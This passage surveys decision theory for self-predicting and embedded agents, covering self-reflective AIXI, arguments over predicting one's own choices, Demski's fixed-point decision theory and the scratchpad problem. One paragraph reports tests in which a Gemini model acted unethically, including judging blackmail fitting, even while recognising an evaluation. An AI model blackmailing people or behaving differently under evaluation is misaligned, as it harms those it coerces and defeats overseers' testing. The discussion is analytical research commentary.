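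As an alternative to the reflective oracle, Meulemans and colleagues also constructed a predictor whose hypotheses can consult the predictor itself, and they proved that it exists. They support their theory with theorems and worked examples rather than experiments. They suggest that it suits current AI systems built on large sequence models, because these models predict both the system's actions and its observations.

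### Can an agent predict a choice while making it?

Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign probabilities to the actions it is choosing between. Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn held that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the options.

One argument for this view treats a probability as a willingness to bet. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and the difference is worth $1 to her. If someone offers her $5 to drink coffee, she will accept and drink it, however unlikely she previously thought that was. Her bets on her own choice therefore depend on the size of the prize and not on what she expected to do. The other main argument is that probabilities for one's own choices would be useless. To choose a drink, she needs to know how much she would enjoy each one, not how likely she is to order it.

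James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have all defended self-prediction against these arguments. The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure some beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs don't exist. An athlete can have an opinion about whether she will win a race even if a large bet would make her run faster. Joyce also argued that a person's beliefs about her present choice can help make themselves true, so she doesn't need to base them on evidence about her past behavior.

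Levi and Spohn's objection applies to the options an agent is considering now. Self-reflective AIXI chooses its present action and predicts its later ones, so the objection barely affects it, even if Levi and Spohn are right. Wyeth accepts the slogan as a description of AIXI.

The probability an agent assigns to its present action matters in one way, because the agent can't condition on an action with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring every history to have nonzero probability, and in Wyeth's construction no probability reaches zero. But as an agent learns its own policy, the probabilities of the actions it rejects may come very close to zero. Wyeth considers the effect on the agent's estimates an open problem. For instance, after a thousand rounds of cooperation, an agent's belief about what would follow if it defected depends entirely on the hypotheses under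 which it might still defect.

Self-knowledge might also remove the evidence that coupled beliefs rely on. If the evidential agent in the toxoplasmosis problem first notices how much it wants to pet the kitten, it may already have all the evidence of infection that petting would provide. It can then pet the kitten without becoming more confident that it is infected. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defense of evidential decision theory. Others had used models of deliberation in Newcomb's problem to argue against the defense. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that a better understanding of deliberation leads to processes for which it works, although he calls his proposal modest. An evidential agent that deliberated this way would take both boxes, and two copies of it might defect against each other.

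### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", builds a more radical theory on Joyce's point about self-fulfilling beliefs. Its agent chooses what to believe instead of choosing actions, and parts of the world respond to those beliefs.

What the agent starts with is a function *b* instead of a set of probabilities. If the agent came to hold the probabilities *p*, then *b(p)* would be the probabilities of what would actually happen. The agent has to satisfy two constraints:

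- Its probabilities must not refute themselves, so it must settle on a fixed point, where *b(p)* = *p*.
- If there are several fixed points, it must settle on the one with the highest expected utility.

A fixed point always exists if *b* is continuous, meaning that a small change in *p* never makes *b(p)* jump. Kollin pointed out in a comment that Hilary Greaves examined such cases in 2013, though she asked only what it is rational to believe.

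Suppose an engineer connects a robot's motor directly to the robot's belief about whether the motor will run, so that a belief with probability *p* makes the motor run with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A belief of 60% makes the motor run 65% of the time, and a belief of 40% makes it run 35% of the time. The belief matches the actual probability only at the fixed points, which are 0%, 50% and 100%. If the robot wants the motor to run, it settles on 100%, and the motor runs. *FixDT* needs no list of actions and no output channel, because an action is an event whose probability depends on the agent's beliefs. That would remove one of the main differences between Alexei, who has a fixed set of buttons, and Emmy, who doesn't.

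The robot still has to learn what it controls, which is the hard part. It sees only whether the motor runs, not the function *b*. Suppose it gives half its weight to the true rule and half to a false hypothesis that the motor runs with half the probability the robot assigns to it. A belief of 100% is no longer stable, because the mixture then predicts 75%. The only remaining fixed point is 0%, so the robot settles there and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the false one never loses weight, and the robot never learns that it could have started the motor. In the same way, the agent on the island never learns that it would have swum.

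Demski distinguishes attractive fixed points from repulsive ones. A fixed point is attractive if, when the agent's belief is close to it, reality is closer still. When the robot is 90% sure that the motor will run, the motor runs 97% of the time, which rewards hypotheses that push the belief towards 100%. The fixed point at 50% is repulsive, because when the belief is slightly off 50% in either direction, reality is further off. Demski tentatively concludes that an agent can learn the attractive fixed points but not the repulsive ones. This limitation matters because the agent may learn a terrible fixed point and be unable to learn a wonderful one.

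He considered two ways to make good outcomes attractive, and neither satisfied him. An engineer could build motors that shift the robot's probabilities towards success before responding to them, but then the motors would be making the decision. Alternatively, the agent could bias its own probabilities. In Demski's example, a news network notices that there are always about 5% more bank runs than it forecasts. Honest reporters would keep raising the forecast, which would cause more runs. If the network instead cuts its forecasts by 10%, it may calm depositors, but only until they learn to add the 10% back. The network would also no longer be publishing honest probabilities.

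A review published with *FixDT* gives a more optimistic account of attractive fixed points. It sketches an agent that learns which of two coins it controls, where the other coin is fair. At first the agent gives equal weight to both possibilities. Under the review's response rule, it can settle on believing that coin A has a 68% chance of landing heads. If it does control coin A, the coin lands heads 85% of the time, which is evidence for the correct hypothesis. As that hypothesis gains weight, the agent can settle on stronger beliefs, until it controls the coin almost completely. Under a rule that makes the useful fixed points repulsive, there is only one fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose. The sketch supports Demski's distinction, but it covers only two simple hypotheses and is not a general theorem.

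*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 forum post, applies a similar idea to language models. It defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them. By itself, this definition is too broad. "I will be hydrated" may come true whenever someone believes it, but only because the belief leads her to drink water. The post therefore limits actions to the smallest set of such beliefs through which the rest affect the outside world.

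As evidence, the post discusses tests in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved unethically about 25% of the time even when it recognized the situation as an evaluation. A model with stable goals might be expected to behave well when it thinks someone is watching, whereas a predictor might continue the story in whatever way fits best. In one case, the model wrote that blackmail fitted the scenario. These results are suggestive, but a model with ordinary goals might also act badly if it thought the evaluators wanted it to. The post acknowledges that the theory lacks a full mathematical model.

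### The scratchpad problem

Self-AIXI, self-reflective AIXI and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues represent their own behavior far better than the metareasoning programs of earlier decades did, but they never need to decide what to compute. As Wyeth puts it, "AIXI just isn't computationally bounded", so it has no reason to limit its computation or to use a calculator or a scratchpad. He credits this point to Demski, who calls it the scratchpad problem.

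Suppose an agent must choose between two contracts, and comparing them takes a page of arithmetic. A person would write down the intermediate results because she can't keep them all in her head. An agent with unlimited computation already has the answer, so writing anything down doesn't change its beliefs *b* about the contracts. In Russell and Wefald's formula, the expected value of its best action is *U(b)* both before and after the computation, so the value of the computation is the negative of its cost. The same is true for every other problem.

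An embedded agent with limited computation could use the world around it to think, for example by writing on paper or building a faster computer. To do this, it would need a model of itself, to foresee that a mark on the page would change its later beliefs, and a reason to save computation. Self-reflective AIXI has the model but no reason to save computation, so the theory cannot explain this behavior.

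Wyeth tried to combine the two by imagining an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a reasoner with limited computation. He concluded that the adviser was too powerful to make the arrangement interesting, and that the theory of AIXI can't directly address limited computation, although studying approximations of AIXI might help. He now asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act, though he accepts that the question may not be well defined. Any agent inside a world with limited computation must have limited computation itself, so the result could be a "theory of nothing". One could consider a series of agents and worlds with increasing computation, but the answer might then depend on how quickly the agent's computation grows relative to the world's.
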